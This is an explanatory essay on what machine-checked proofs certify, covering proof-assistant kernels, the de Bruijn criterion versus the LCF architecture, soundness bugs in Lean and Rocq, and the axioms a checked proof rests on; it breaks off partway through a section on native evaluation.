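# What a machine-checked proof certifies, and what must still be trusted

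## What happens when a computer checks a proof?

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs. The user writes a statement and a proof in a formal language, and the program tests each step against a fixed set of logical rules, then accepts the theorem or reports an error. Lean, Rocq (Coq until 2025) and Isabelle are among the best known. Mathematicians use them to check proofs of theorems, and engineers use them to prove that software, chips or network protocols meet their specifications.

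*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A person could in principle do this by hand, but there are far too many steps. Even with computers, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 years of human labor. AI has made the work much faster. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with 13 million lines of Lean generated in 11 days. In November, people hurried to check an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, as *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts. Nobody is going to read 13 million lines, so nearly all the confidence anyone has in such a proof comes from the program that accepted it.

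Every proof assistant implements a formal system, which consists of a language with an exact grammar, axioms (statements that a proof may use without proving them), and rules of inference. These are precise enough for a machine to tell whether a step obeys them. The system varies between proof assistants. Van Doorn's slides *The internals of Lean* (2024) list Mizar under set theory, HOL Light under simple type theory, and Lean and Coq under dependent type theory. In dependent type theory, statements and proofs are expressions of the same language as numbers and functions.

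### From source text to verdict

One obviously true theorem is that if p and q both hold, then q and p both hold. A Lean user might write it like this.

```
theorem and_commutative (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  intro h
  apply And.intro
  exact And.right h
  exact And.left h
```

The top line states that p ∧ q → q ∧ p for any two propositions p and q, where ∧ means "and" and → means "implies". The four lines under it are tactics, which are instructions for building a proof. `intro h` assumes p ∧ q and names the assumption h. `apply And.intro` splits the goal q ∧ p into two smaller goals, q and p. The last two lines prove q from the right half of h and p from the left half.

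Several programs now handle this text. In the sequence laid out in The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation*, a parser turns the characters into a syntax tree, and macro expansion swaps convenient notation for something plainer, so that `p ∧ q` becomes `And p q`. Then comes the elaborator, the large program that translates what users write into Lean's small core language. It fills in whatever the user left unsaid, and it runs the tactics. A tactic is a common kind of metaprogram, meaning code that runs inside the proof assistant and builds or submits proofs; users can write their own. None of the four tactic lines survives this stage. What comes out, leaving aside some punctuation, is a proof term:

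```
fun (p q : Prop) (h : And p q) =>
  And.intro q p (And.right p q h) (And.left p q h)
```

A proof term is a complete formal proof in the core language. The user didn't specify which propositions `And.intro` should join or in which order, so the elaborator worked that out and recorded it in the term.

The kernel runs last. It receives the statement and the term and decides whether to accept them. Lean's official kernel, a C++ program, does not search for proofs or fill in missing pieces. It also has no separate test for whether recursive functions terminate, because the elaborator must already have rewritten them in a form that guarantees termination. If the kernel accepts the proof, Lean adds the theorem to its environment, the store of definitions and theorems that later proofs may use, and two blue check marks appear beside the theorem in the editor.

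For the proof itself, only the kernel in this chain needs to be trusted. If a tactic is buggy or the elaborator mistranslates a step, the kernel should reject the resulting term and the user gets an error message, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) relied on this when more than fifty contributors, many of them strangers to one another, settled some 22 million possible implications between algebraic laws. People in the field call everything that must work correctly for an accepted theorem to deserve belief the trusted base. Lean also lets users export proof terms so that a small independent program can check them again, which is the idea behind the de Bruijn criterion.

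Lean is an open system, and a metaprogram can deliberately add a theorem to the environment without sending it to the kernel. A separate tool, lean4checker, catches this by replaying the whole environment through the kernel. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the blue check marks appear even when a theorem depends on an earlier one whose proof is unfinished. Lean treats the unfinished part as an axiom, which the command `#print axioms` reveals. For `and_commutative`, the command finds no axioms.

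### How a type checker can check proofs

The kernel is a type checker. In programming, a type checker prevents errors such as adding a number to a name. Each expression has a type, each function declares which types it takes and returns, and the checker verifies that they match. Lean checks proofs the same way, by treating a proposition as a type and a proof as a term of that type. The line `h : And p q` can therefore be read as "h is a value of type And p q" or as "h is a proof of p and q". An implication p → q is the type of functions that turn any proof of p into a proof of q. Theorem Proving in Lean 4's *Propositions and Proofs* explains that checking a proof means checking that a term has the right type.

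For the term above, the kernel goes roughly as follows:

1. It takes p and q as arbitrary propositions and h as a term of type `And p q`.
2. `And.right` has a declared type: from a proof of `And a b` it returns a proof of b. With p for a and q for b, `And.right p q h` has type q. By the same reasoning `And.left p q h` has type p.
3. `And.intro` takes a proof of a and a proof of b and returns a proof of `And a b`. Here q stands for a and p for b, the two arguments have types q and p as required, and the result has type `And q p`.
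4. The whole function therefore takes a proof of `And p q` to a proof of `And q p`. That is the type in the theorem's statement, so the kernel accepts.

If the user had forgotten to swap the halves, the function would have had type `And p q → And p q`, and the kernel would have rejected it because that type doesn't match the statement. The check never depends on what p and q are about.

Some steps also require calculation. Lean proves 2 + 2 = 4 with a single word, `rfl`, short for reflexivity, the rule that everything equals itself. A proof by `rfl` has a type of the form x = x, and 2 + 2 = 4 doesn't look like that, so the kernel has to apply the definition of addition and check that both sides come to the same number. The proof term contains none of that arithmetic. In Mathematics and Computation's *What is a formal proof?*, Andrej Bauer points out that proof terms in systems like Coq are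 not the full derivations a logician would write down, because they omit large stretches of equality reasoning that the checker rebuilds each time it runs. A proof term is complete only in the sense that the kernel can check it without further information. Because the kernel has to compute as well as compare, its code has more places where a mistake could occur.

### Why one proof of False is enough

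In Lean, `False` is a proposition with no proofs, which means it is a type with no members. Its one rule, `False.elim`, turns a proof of `False` into a proof of any proposition. This is ordinary reasoning by cases. To draw a conclusion from a proof, one considers each way the proof could have been built, and since there is no way to build a proof of `False`, there are no cases to check.

A contradiction also yields a proof of False. Lean defines "not p" as p → False, a function from proofs of p to proofs of False, so applying a proof of "not p" to a proof of p gives a proof of False. To show the consequence, Theorem Proving in Lean 4 declares an axiom `unsound : False` and then proves 1 = 0 with the term `False.elim unsound`, which would also prove the Riemann hypothesis or its negation.

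This is why a fault in rarely used kernel code gets so much attention. If the fault allows a proof of False, the kernel's acceptance of a proof no longer shows that the statement is a theorem. The fault does not make the theorems already in the library false, and most of their proofs probably never use the faulty code, but someone has to check whether a given proof depends on the fault.

### Consistent, true, and correctly implemented

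Someone who believes a theorem because Lean accepted it is relying on more than one property, and the properties can fail separately.

A formal system is consistent if it cannot prove False. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system as strong as Lean's logic cannot prove its own consistency, so any proof of its consistency must rely on assumptions from outside the system. Logicians can still show that one system is consistent if another is. Work by Benjamin Werner and Mario Carneiro showed that Lean's logic is consistent exactly if the usual axioms of set theory, called ZFC, are consistent when combined with the assumption that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. These are infinities so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. Few mathematicians worry about relying on this assumption.

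A system is sound if it proves only true statements. Soundness is stronger than consistency, because a consistent system can still prove falsehoods. Take any consistent system T that covers arithmetic, and add the axiom "T proves a contradiction". The enlarged system is still consistent. If it were not, T would refute the new axiom and so prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. But the new axiom is false. It means that some whole number encodes a proof of a contradiction in T, and no such number exists because T is consistent.

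So equal consistency would not by itself show that Lean gets arithmetic right. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) closes much of that gap. It proves that Lean and the set theory just described prove the same formulas of second-order arithmetic, the language of whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Anyone who believes what that set theory proves about numbers should therefore believe Lean's theorems about them too. No proof assistant will settle whether the set theory itself proves only truths, which is a question for philosophers of mathematics.

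Even if a logic is sound on paper, the program that checks proofs in it may implement it incorrectly. In July 2026, a missing check in Lean's kernel allowed it to accept a proof of False. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, classed this as an implementation bug rather than a flaw in the theory, since the logic itself had no proof of False. The theory can also be at fault when the program is correct. A flawless checker for naive set theory, which Russell's paradox broke in 1901, would accept a proof of any statement. Carneiro (2026), in *Lean4Lean*, guards against both kinds of failure by formalizing Lean's theory and verifying a checker's code against it.

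Developers of proof assistants use "soundness bug" to mean a fault in the checker that lets it accept a proof of False. The term does not address whether the logic itself proves only truths. If a user assumes a contradictory axiom and derives False from it, that is not a soundness bug, because the checker has worked correctly. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, calls a checker "consistent" if everything it accepts has a model in set theory, meaning an interpretation in which the accepted theorems are true. False is not true in any interpretation, so a consistent checker can never accept a proof of it, provided the set theory behind the model is itself consistent.

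### Pollack's two questions

Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, imagined someone handing over computer files and announcing a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. To explain how the files could give the recipient a reason to believe it, Pollack divided the problem in two.

The question "Is it a theorem?" is whether the files really contain a derivation in the stated formal system. A machine can answer this formal question, but the reader still has to believe the machine. Pollack's remedy is to check the derivation again with a simple program, short enough for a person to read and understand, so that the reader judges the checker instead of the proof. In describing what this establishes, Pollack says he is "talking about derivability, not about truth."

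The question "What theorem is it?" is about whether the formula at the end of the derivation means what people say it means. No machine can answer this, because the theorem as mathematicians understand it is not formal. Once a trusted checker has accepted the derivation, a reader needs to read only the assumptions, the formal statement, and the definitions it uses, along with the definitions those use in turn. For `and_commutative`, that is hardly more than the definition of `And`. For Fermat's Last Theorem, the reader needs the definitions of whole numbers, addition, powers and inequality, but none of the 13 million lines of proof. Even a two-line statement can go wrong, as Kevin Buzzard shows in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

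The division also changes which programs need to be trusted. The slides *formalizing invisible mathematics* rate a bug in the elaborator as merely annoying, whereas a kernel bug could produce faulty mathematics. That is right for proofs, but an elaborator bug that affects a statement is more serious. The reader sees `p ∧ q → q ∧ p` on a screen, while the kernel checks the core term that the parser and elaborator made from it. If the two differ, the kernel may correctly accept a theorem that nobody meant to state. A contributor in the Zulip Chat Archive of the Lean community says that how the proof elaborates is irrelevant, but the definitions and the statement have to come out right. Pollack had already complained that discussions of small kernels often overlooked parsing and printing.

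De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in 1979 that mathematicians come to believe a theorem gradually, as they discuss and reuse it, whereas people must either believe a machine-checked proof blindly or not believe it at all. Pollack agreed with their account of how mathematicians come to believe theorems but rejected their objection to machine-checked proofs, because any number of people can recheck a formal proof with programs of their own choosing. His reply seems right, and the scramble to check the Riemann proof looks much like the social process the critics had in mind. Pollack did concede that a machine-checked proof depends on empirical knowledge in a way that, on his account, a proof read on paper does not, because the checker runs on a physical machine and belief in that machine rests on physics and testing.

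Pollack thought it unlikely that a fault in the hardware or compiler would cause a checker to accept a bad proof, and "incredible" that independent platforms would produce the same error. He worried more about a bug in the checking program, because it would be present on every machine that ran the program. But if a kernel comes with a proof of its own consistency, de Moura expects that any remaining faults will most likely be in the compiler and the runtime, the support code that runs alongside the program. The table combines Pollack's layers with the assumptions listed in The Lean Language Reference, starting from the hardware.

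| Layer | What has to hold | Pollack's question |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The processor and memory carry out instructions as specified | Is it a theorem? |
| Operating system, compiler, runtime | They run the kernel's code as its authors wrote it | Is it a theorem? |
| Kernel | It accepts only proof terms that the rules of the logic allow | Is it a theorem? |
| Environment | Every earlier theorem the proof uses also passed the kernel | Is it a theorem? |
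| Logic | It is consistent, and what it proves is true on the usual reading | What theorem is it? |
| Axioms | The reader accepts every statement the proof uses without proving it | What theorem is it? |
| Parser, elaborator, printer | The statement on the screen is the one the kernel received | What theorem is it? |
| Meaning | The formal statement and its definitions express the intended claim and, for a claim about a program or device, the model matches the real thing | What theorem is it? |

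## Why is the trusted part kept small?

Programs that search for proofs tend to grow. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) explains that results by Gödel and Turing imply no prover of fixed size is general enough, so developers keep adding methods until the prover can prove the theorems they want. The checker doesn't have to grow too, and the plainest reason to keep it small is that longer programs tend to have more bugs. Appel and colleagues cite an average of one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines in early Java browsers. At that rate, a checker of 400 lines would probably have no such bug, and one of 30,000 lines would have about ten. Checkers may well have fewer bugs per line than browsers, and line counts are a crude measure. Still, a person can read and understand all of a 400-line checker in an afternoon, which hardly anyone will do with 30,000 lines.

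### The de Bruijn criterion

Around 1966 the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn started work on Automath, a language for writing mathematics in complete detail, with a program to check it. Automath did not search for proofs, so the user had to supply every step. Paulson, Isabelle's original developer, recalls in *Why not just use Lean?* (2026) that L. S. van Benthem Jutting had nonetheless used it to check a whole textbook, Landau's *Foundations of Analysis*, by 1977. In *Checking Mathematics with Computer Assistance*, de Bruijn compared a theorem prover to a professor, who does the harder work but chooses the topics, and a checker to a student, who has to digest whatever is assigned. Automath also treated a proof as an object in the language with a type, just like a number. The proof terms of Lean and Rocq follow the same idea.

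Barendregt and Wiedijk's *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics* gave the usual wording of the de Bruijn criterion, which a proof assistant satisfies if it offers "the possibility of independent checking by a small program". The assistant must store complete formal proofs or be able to produce them, and the rules of its logic must be few and simple enough for a small program to check. A proof may take several megabytes, but the checker only has to test whether each step follows one of the rules. Pollack's remedy, rechecking a proof with a simple program, requires an assistant that meets the criterion.

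A small checker is enough because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. An algorithm can decide whether a given text proves a given statement, but no algorithm can decide for every statement whether a proof exists. Factoring is similar. A short multiplication confirms that 1,111,111 is 239 times 4,649, even if someone found the factors by luck or with a buggy program.

De Bruijn discussed a harder case, in which a program searches through combinations and reports that a problem has exactly 24,103 solutions. He did not accept the run itself as a proof. At most, one would have a proof that if an ideal machine running the program reports 24,103, then the problem has that many solutions. But a refined version could write out a formal proof, which a checker could check even if nobody ever read it. However complicated or buggy the search program is, it then needs no more trust than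 a Lean tactic does.

*A Survey on Theorem Provers in Formal Methods* (2019) uses the term "de Bruijn criterion" more loosely, to mean only that a system has a kernel through which all its mathematics must pass. Isabelle and HOL meet that definition, although the survey lists both as having no proof terms. Under Barendregt and Wiedijk's wording, a kernel isn't enough, because a skeptic needs a proof to check.

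### The LCF architecture

De Bruijn disapproved of "black box systems" that fill a gap in a proof and then throw the details away, which seemed to him "slightly against the ethical principles of justification". Such systems were built when computer memory was scarce. According to Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, Robin Milner's 1972 proof assistant, Stanford LCF, stored its proofs on a machine with little more than 1 MB of memory, shared by dozens of researchers. To save memory, Milner designed its successor, Edinburgh LCF, to carry out the steps of a proof without recording them and keep only the theorem. His colleague Mike Gordon compared this to a lecturer with a small blackboard who rubs out earlier parts of a proof to make room for later ones.

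Without a record, something else has to guarantee that every theorem came from a proof. Milner used the type system of a programming language, ML, which Milner designed for this purpose:

1. The kernel defines a data type, here called `thm`, whose values are theorems. Each value holds a statement and the assumptions it depends on.
2. The kernel makes this type abstract. Code outside the kernel can store theorems and pass them around, but it can't build one directly.
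3. The kernel offers the axioms as ready-made theorems and each inference rule as a function that returns a theorem. The function for modus ponens, for example, takes a theorem A → B and a theorem A, checks that the two match, and returns B. If they don't match, it fails.
4. The type checker of the programming language rejects any program that tries to create a `thm` in another way.

In simplified notation, a proof of the theorem about p and q from the previous section would look like this. The comment beside each line gives the theorem that the call returns, with its assumptions to the left of ⊢.

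```
let h  = assume (p ∧ q)         (* p ∧ q ⊢ p ∧ q *)
let hq = and_right h            (* p ∧ q ⊢ q *)
let hp = and_left h             (* p ∧ q ⊢ p *)
let c  = and_intro hq hp        (* p ∧ q ⊢ q ∧ p *)
let t  = discharge (p ∧ q) c    (* ⊢ p ∧ q → q ∧ p *)
```

These are the same steps as in Lean's proof term. Lean stores them as a term that the kernel checks afterward. Here the kernel checks each step as it happens, and at the end `t` holds the theorem but no record of the steps.

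A tactic in such a system is an ordinary program that eventually calls the kernel's functions. HOL Light users can type any code in OCaml, a descendant of ML, and Paulson's *Formalising Mathematics In Simple Type Theory* (2018) notes that even incorrect code cannot make HOL Light produce false theorems. *HOList* (2019), an environment for training machine-learning systems on HOL Light, depends on this. Its search for proofs runs outside OCaml. To avoid having to trust the search or the software connecting it to HOL Light, its developers wrote a tool that turns each finished proof into OCaml code, which HOL Light then loads and runs through its trusted core.

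The protection depends on the programming language, and OCaml includes an operation, `Obj.magic`, that treats a value of one type as a value of any other. Carneiro (2018), in *proof assistants and foundations of mathematics*, wrote that the popular attitude to known OCaml exploits of HOL Light was that users should take care not to use them. Kubota quotes a message to the Isabelle mailing list in which Makarius Wenzel, a developer of Isabelle, calls it wrong to assume "that any of the LCF-style provers is 100% correct". Hardly anyone will forge a theorem with such an exploit by accident, so these exploits matter mainly to someone who receives a proof from a person they distrust.

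### What each design stores and trusts

| | Stored proof terms | LCF architecture |
|---|---|---|
| What remains after a proof succeeds | The theorem and its complete proof term | The theorem, and the source text the user wrote |
| What a doubter can check again | The proof term, with another program on another machine | The source text, by running the proof assistant again |
| What the doubter has to trust | The logic and a checker of their own choice | The logic, the assistant's kernel, and the language that protects it |
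| Main cost | Memory and storage | No proof that a separate program can check |

In everyday use, Lean is closer to the right-hand column than the table suggests. Its kernel normally runs in the same process as user-written metaprograms, which Sebastian Ullrich, a Lean developer, called "inherently problematic for absolute soundness" in the Zulip Chat Archive. Users can avoid the problem by exporting the proof term and checking it elsewhere.

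A system can also combine both designs, because the LCF architecture makes stored proofs optional. Isabelle has this architecture but can record proof terms, and Nipkow and Roßkopf built a separate checker for them, described in *Isabelle's Metalogic* (2021). With the checker switched on, Isabelle took 26 minutes to process 10,000 lines of basic material in higher-order logic, and the checker accounted for about nine-tenths of running times like this one. Nipkow and Roßkopf attribute much of the delay to inefficient data structures, so a better checker would presumably be faster. Other HOL systems can use OpenTheory, a format for exchanging proofs.

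### What real kernels contain

Kernel sizes differ by a factor of more than fifty. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (Hales, 2014) gives the figure for HOL Light, and *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (Sozeau, 2021) gives the one for Rocq. The counts don't all cover the same things, so only the large differences mean much.

| System | Size | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| HOL Light | About 400 lines of OCaml | Types, terms, theorems and inference rules of higher-order logic |
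| Isabelle | About 2,500 lines for the type of theorems alone | Inference rules and type classes; code for terms, types and unification comes on top |
| Rocq | About 20,000 lines of OCaml and 10,000 of C | Dependent types, universes, inductive types, pattern matching, recursion, a virtual machine for fast computation |
| Lean 4 | A C++ program | Dependent types, universes, inductive types including nested ones, projections, arithmetic on large numbers |
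| Appel and colleagues' checker | 803 lines of C and 1,865 lines of axioms and definitions | A parser, a type checker, a little arithmetic, a description of a processor |

Appel and colleagues set out to build the smallest useful proof checker. It receives a program for the Sparc processor from an untrusted source, together with a proof that the program never executes an illegal instruction or touches memory outside a given range. Type checking and term comparison take only 167 lines, and the parser takes 428. More than half of the trusted lines describe the processor's instructions, and a reader has to trust those because they are part of the theorem's statement. To keep the rest small, the team gave up conveniences such as letting users omit arguments that a program can infer. Supporting that would have added about 5,000 lines to the trusted base, so the team rewrote its definitions with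 every argument spelled out.

HOL Light comes close to this size because its logic is simple. Rocq's kernel has to enforce conditions that HOL Light's doesn't have to check, and *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) names two of them as particular sources of critical bugs. The first is that recursive functions must terminate, which the kernel has to check because Rocq users can define such functions directly. Otherwise someone could define a function `loop` that takes a number n, is declared to return a result of any type A, and just calls `loop n` again. With False for A, `loop 0` would be a proof of False. The second is that the constraints on the order of universes, the levels into which Rocq sorts its types to prevent paradoxes like Russell's, must be consistent.

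In *Response to Lasse Rempe-Gillen*, Wiedijk (2014) denied that the whole field is devoted to small kernels, saying that only the HOL systems have them. Wiedijk described Coq's kernel as large and said that Mizar, PVS and ACL2 have no small kernel.

Lean's designers wanted to do better than Coq, partly because people periodically reported soundness bugs in Coq. According to Carneiro, nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3 during its release history. Lean 4 then added arithmetic on large numbers, nested inductive types (types that occur inside other types in their own definitions) and projections (a direct way to read one field of a structure). The developers added these for reasons such as speed, and introduced some soundness bugs in the process.

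It is hard to resist adding code to the checker for speed. Even Appel and colleagues did so once, adding 55 lines for arithmetic on 32-bit numbers. Listing the same facts as axioms would have taken millions of lines.

### Why Lean and Rocq build in inductive types

An inductive type is defined by listing every way to build its members. There are two ways to build a natural number: 0 is a natural number, and if n is a natural number, so is its successor S(n). Since there are no other ways, we can prove statements about all natural numbers by induction and define functions on them by recursion.

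Lean passes the user's list of constructors to the kernel as a declaration. The kernel checks that the declaration has a permitted form, then adds the type and its recursor, a function that provides both induction and recursion. It also adds rules for computing with the recursor. Carneiro models these rules as extra definitional equalities, which are pairs of expressions that the kernel treats as the same without proof. Induction for the natural numbers is therefore supplied by the kernel, not proved by users. If the code that checks declarations accepts a bad one, it may become possible to prove False.

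*Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) describes how HOL systems handle inductive definitions and recursive functions outside the kernel. A package written in ML turns the user's declaration into an operation on sets and takes the smallest set that the operation leaves unchanged. For the natural numbers, this is the smallest set that contains 0 and the successor of each of its members. Induction is then an ordinary theorem about this set. For a recursive function, the package needs a well-founded relation, which is one without infinite descending chains. It proves by induction along this relation that a function satisfying the user's equations exists. Every step goes through the kernel's few rules, so a bug in the package can make it fail but cannot make it prove a false theorem. Paulson, who did some of this work, describes it as laborious.

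Paulson is not sure why dependent type theories don't do the same, but he suspects a technical reason, and there are at least two. Lean and Rocq descend from the Calculus of Constructions, which had no inductive types. That calculus can encode the natural numbers as functions, but it cannot prove the induction principle for the encoded numbers. Sozeau recounts that Christine Paulin-Mohring's scheme for inductive types extended the calculus.

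The second reason is that dependent types can contain numbers. A Lean user may have a list of length 2 + 2 and need a list of length 4. The kernel treats these as the same type because it can run the recursive definition of addition, as it does for `rfl`. If addition came from a theorem proved outside the kernel, the equation would still hold, but users would have to cite it whenever they moved a list from one type to the other. They already have to do this in some cases because, as Paulson points out, the types T(N+1) and T(1+N) count as different when N is a variable. He adds that testing definitional equality still takes a lot of computation. In HOL, types don't contain terms, so the kernel never has to run a recursive function to compare two types.

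### The dispute over proof terms

Paulson argued against Lean's design on July 30, 2026, days after Lean's kernel had accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture because of a bug in the handling of nested inductive types. He started from Milner's discovery that an abstract type can guarantee that every theorem has a proof, so the proof need not be stored. *Why don't you use dependent types?* (Paulson, 2025) had already called proof terms, which store the proof, "completely unnecessary and a huge waste of space". Defenders of proof terms reply that an independent program can recheck them. Paulson knew of no case where such a program had caught an error the kernel missed, and the main independent checker for Lean had also accepted the Collatz disproof.

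Paulson compares keeping proof terms to towing a spare car in case the first one breaks down, then finding that the spare doesn't work either and that towing it caused the breakdown. The towing problem corresponds to the kernel, since only the calculi with proof terms seem to need everything in it. Paulson also borrows Bertrand Russell's 1919 remark that postulating what one wants has the advantages of theft over honest toil. HOL systems derive inductive types, whereas Lean and Rocq postulate them, and soundness bugs in both have come from the postulated parts. For anyone who cares mainly about soundness, this view favors HOL Light, HOL4, or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light.

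Paulson also argues against storing proofs because Lean and Rocq have proof irrelevance, which means that all proofs of a proposition count as equal. He concludes that the stored terms "denote nothing". This shows only that Lean could discard a proof after checking it without affecting later mathematics. Someone who distrusts the original check still needs the proof. Paulson would rather give that person a proof text that people can read, which is a good answer for a proof of ordinary length but not for one of 13 million lines.

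Storing proofs does not by itself require a large kernel. Appel and colleagues' checker reads complete proof terms, and its type checking takes 167 lines of code. Automath also stored its proofs, and Paulson describes it as a weak language, just powerful enough to express the rules of other logics. The kernels of Lean and Rocq include inductive types because the designers of these systems chose a rich type theory in which types can depend on computation.

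Paulson has a better case on computation than the one in the July post. Barendregt and Wiedijk distinguish ephemeral proofs, which a system checks step by step and discards, from petrified ones, which it stores. An LCF system can carry out a million steps of arithmetic and discard each one. Storing a million steps takes a lot of space, so systems with petrified proofs often adopt what Barendregt and Wiedijk call the Poincaré Principle: certain equations need no proof if the checker can confirm them by calculating. Lean's one-word proof of 2 + 2 = 4 relies on it. Barendregt and Wiedijk admit that the principle makes it harder to keep the checker small, but think it justifiable because the basic steps of computation are simple. Those steps are also slow, however, and Rocq's virtual machine and Lean's arithmetic on large numbers exist to speed them up.

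De Moura made his case for proof terms two days after Paulson's post, in the postmortem on the Collatz bug. He was responding to a proposal to restrict metaprogramming so that nobody could send the kernel a malformed declaration. He replied that an attacker could still bypass the elaborator by writing Lean's compiled files directly or modifying memory. Soundness therefore can't depend on an untrusted component to avoid building bad terms. The kernel itself has to reject them, in its own process, and de Moura counts this separation among the main advantages of proof terms.

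The Lean Language Reference describes a tool, Comparator, that builds a submitted proof inside a sandbox, an isolated environment from which malicious code should not be able to escape, and exports the proof term as data. Outside the sandbox, it replays the proof through Lean's kernel and checks that the theorem is the one the recipient asked for. An LCF theorem on its own can't be exported and rechecked this way. It is a value in the memory of a running program, and the only reason to believe it is that the type system let the program create it, so an attacker who gets around the type system can forge a theorem that looks exactly like a real one.

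These two arguments are mostly compatible, since Paulson's main complaint is about the rules a kernel contains and de Moura's point is about where it runs. A system could have a kernel as small as HOL Light's and still export every proof for checking in a separate process. Each measure also covers a weakness in the other. Isolation would not have stopped the Collatz proof, because the kernel itself lacked a check, and a small kernel does not help if an attacker can tamper with the process it runs in.

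People disagree about whether proofs are worth storing, and the answer depends on where the proofs come from. Paulson acknowledged in 2022 that the de Bruijn criterion suits a recipient who completely distrusts the supplied proof, but thought that designing a proof assistant to withstand a dishonest contractor "smacks of paranoia". That seems fair for mathematicians who check their own work on their own machines, and the LCF architecture protects them from the mistakes they are likely to make. When people accept a proof from a stranger, the stranger may have built it to fool the checker, so they are better off with a stored proof that they can check again on another machine.

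## Which axioms does a checked proof rest on?

Every theorem a proof checker accepts is conditional on the axioms its proof uses. Rechecking a stored proof on another machine can confirm that the conclusion follows from those axioms, but not that they are true. In Lean, anyone can declare an axiom by giving it a name and a statement, and the kernel checks only that the statement is well formed. The *Axioms* chapter of Lean's reference manual warns that Lean cannot check whether new axioms are consistent.

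An axiom can look harmless and still make everything provable:

```
axiom sub_then_add (a b : Nat) : a - b + b = a
theorem anything (p : Prop) : p := absurd (sub_then_add 0 1) (by decide)
```

The axiom on the top line is that a - b + b = a, as in school arithmetic. But Lean's natural numbers include no negatives, so Lean defines 0 - 1 as 0. Setting a to 0 and b to 1 therefore turns the axiom into 1 = 0. On the next line, `decide` proves by calculation that this is false, and `absurd` uses the contradiction to prove any proposition p. The kernel correctly accepts both lines.

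An axiom can also be reasonable in one setting and contradictory in another. In many programming languages, a function that works on lists of every type cannot inspect the elements, so it can only rearrange, drop or repeat them. Applying such a function and then changing each element therefore gives the same result as changing the elements first. Assuming this as an axiom in Lean leads to a contradiction, because Lean's standard axioms imply that there is a function that returns the empty list if the elements are natural numbers and otherwise returns the list unchanged. For a list with one element of some other type, applying this function and then replacing the element with 42 gives a list containing 42, whereas replacing the element first gives the empty list.

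### The three standard axioms

Lean comes with three mathematical axioms, which Lean's *Axioms and Computation* explains at length.

Propositional extensionality, `propext`, says that two propositions are equal if each implies the other. A proof can then substitute one for the other anywhere.

The quotient soundness axiom, `Quot.sound`, lets Lean treat related things as equal. Suppose two whole numbers are related if they leave the same remainder when divided by 7. Lean has built-in rules for forming a new type from the whole numbers and this relation, but those rules would hold even if the new type were just a copy of the whole numbers, with 3 and 10 distinct. The axiom makes 3 and 10 equal in the new type. It also implies function extensionality, the principle that two functions are equal if they give equal results on every input.

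The axiom of choice, `Classical.choice`, takes a proof that a type has at least one member and produces a member. The proof contains no information about which member to pick, so Lean can't compile a program that uses the axiom to get its data.

Together these axioms imply the law of the excluded middle, that every proposition p is either true or false. This is Diaconescu's theorem. To prove it, let U be the set of propositions x for which "x = True, or p" holds, and let V be the set for which "x = False, or p" holds. True is in U and False is in V, so neither set is empty, and the axiom of choice gives a member u of U and a member v of V. By the definitions of U and V, either p holds, or u is True and v is False, so that u and v differ. If p holds, every proposition is in both sets, so U and V are equal by extensionality, and choice gives the same member for each. So if u and v differ, p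 is false. Therefore either p or "not p" holds.

These axioms seem safe because all three are true in ordinary set theory. One can read each proposition as a set that is empty if the proposition is false and has a single member if it is true. Two propositions that imply each other are then the same set. A quotient becomes a set of equivalence classes, and choice follows from set theory's own axiom of choice. Ho (2024) asked in *Consistency of choice + fun ext + prop ext axioms* how to defend using the three together, and a reply cited Carneiro's thesis, which contains the consistency result described earlier. Carneiro notes that the kernel alone implements a theory without these axioms, but that the soundness proof covers the theory with them. A constructive mathematician may still reject choice because it allows one to assert that things exist without showing how to find them, but that objection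 concerns what the theorems mean and gives no reason to expect a contradiction.

### What the list of axioms reports

The command `#print axioms` traces a theorem's direct and indirect dependencies and lists every axiom it finds. An axiom used in a minor lemma therefore appears in the list for every theorem that relies on that lemma.

| Entry in the list | How it gets there | What the reader has to accept |
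|---|---|---|
| `propext`, `Quot.sound`, `Classical.choice` | Ordinary classical reasoning | Principles that hold in standard set theory |
| `sorryAx` | Someone left a gap, or part of the proof failed | Nothing yet, because the proof is unfinished |
| A name containing `_native` | A tactic ran compiled code | One result of that code |
| Any other name | A user declared an axiom | That axiom |

The placeholder `sorry` closes any goal, so a user can sketch a long proof and fill in the pieces later. Lean implements it with `sorryAx`, an axiom that asserts any statement. Carneiro points out that Lean's full set of axioms is therefore inconsistent by design. This does no harm as long as people check which axioms a theorem depends on before they believe it.

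Users also have legitimate reasons to declare their own axioms, such as exploring what would follow from an idea before proving it. The command shows the name of such an axiom, but a person has to judge whether the axiom is true. Projects can also make a build fail if the list of axioms for an important theorem changes, which catches an unwanted axiom introduced by a library update.

### Native evaluation

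Some proofs depend on a long calculation. With the tactic `decide`, the kernel does the calculation by unfolding definitions, which is slow. Native evaluation, which users usually invoke with `native_decide`, runs compiled code instead and accepts the output on trust. Henrik Böving, a Lean developer, says this is faster by several orders of magnitude.

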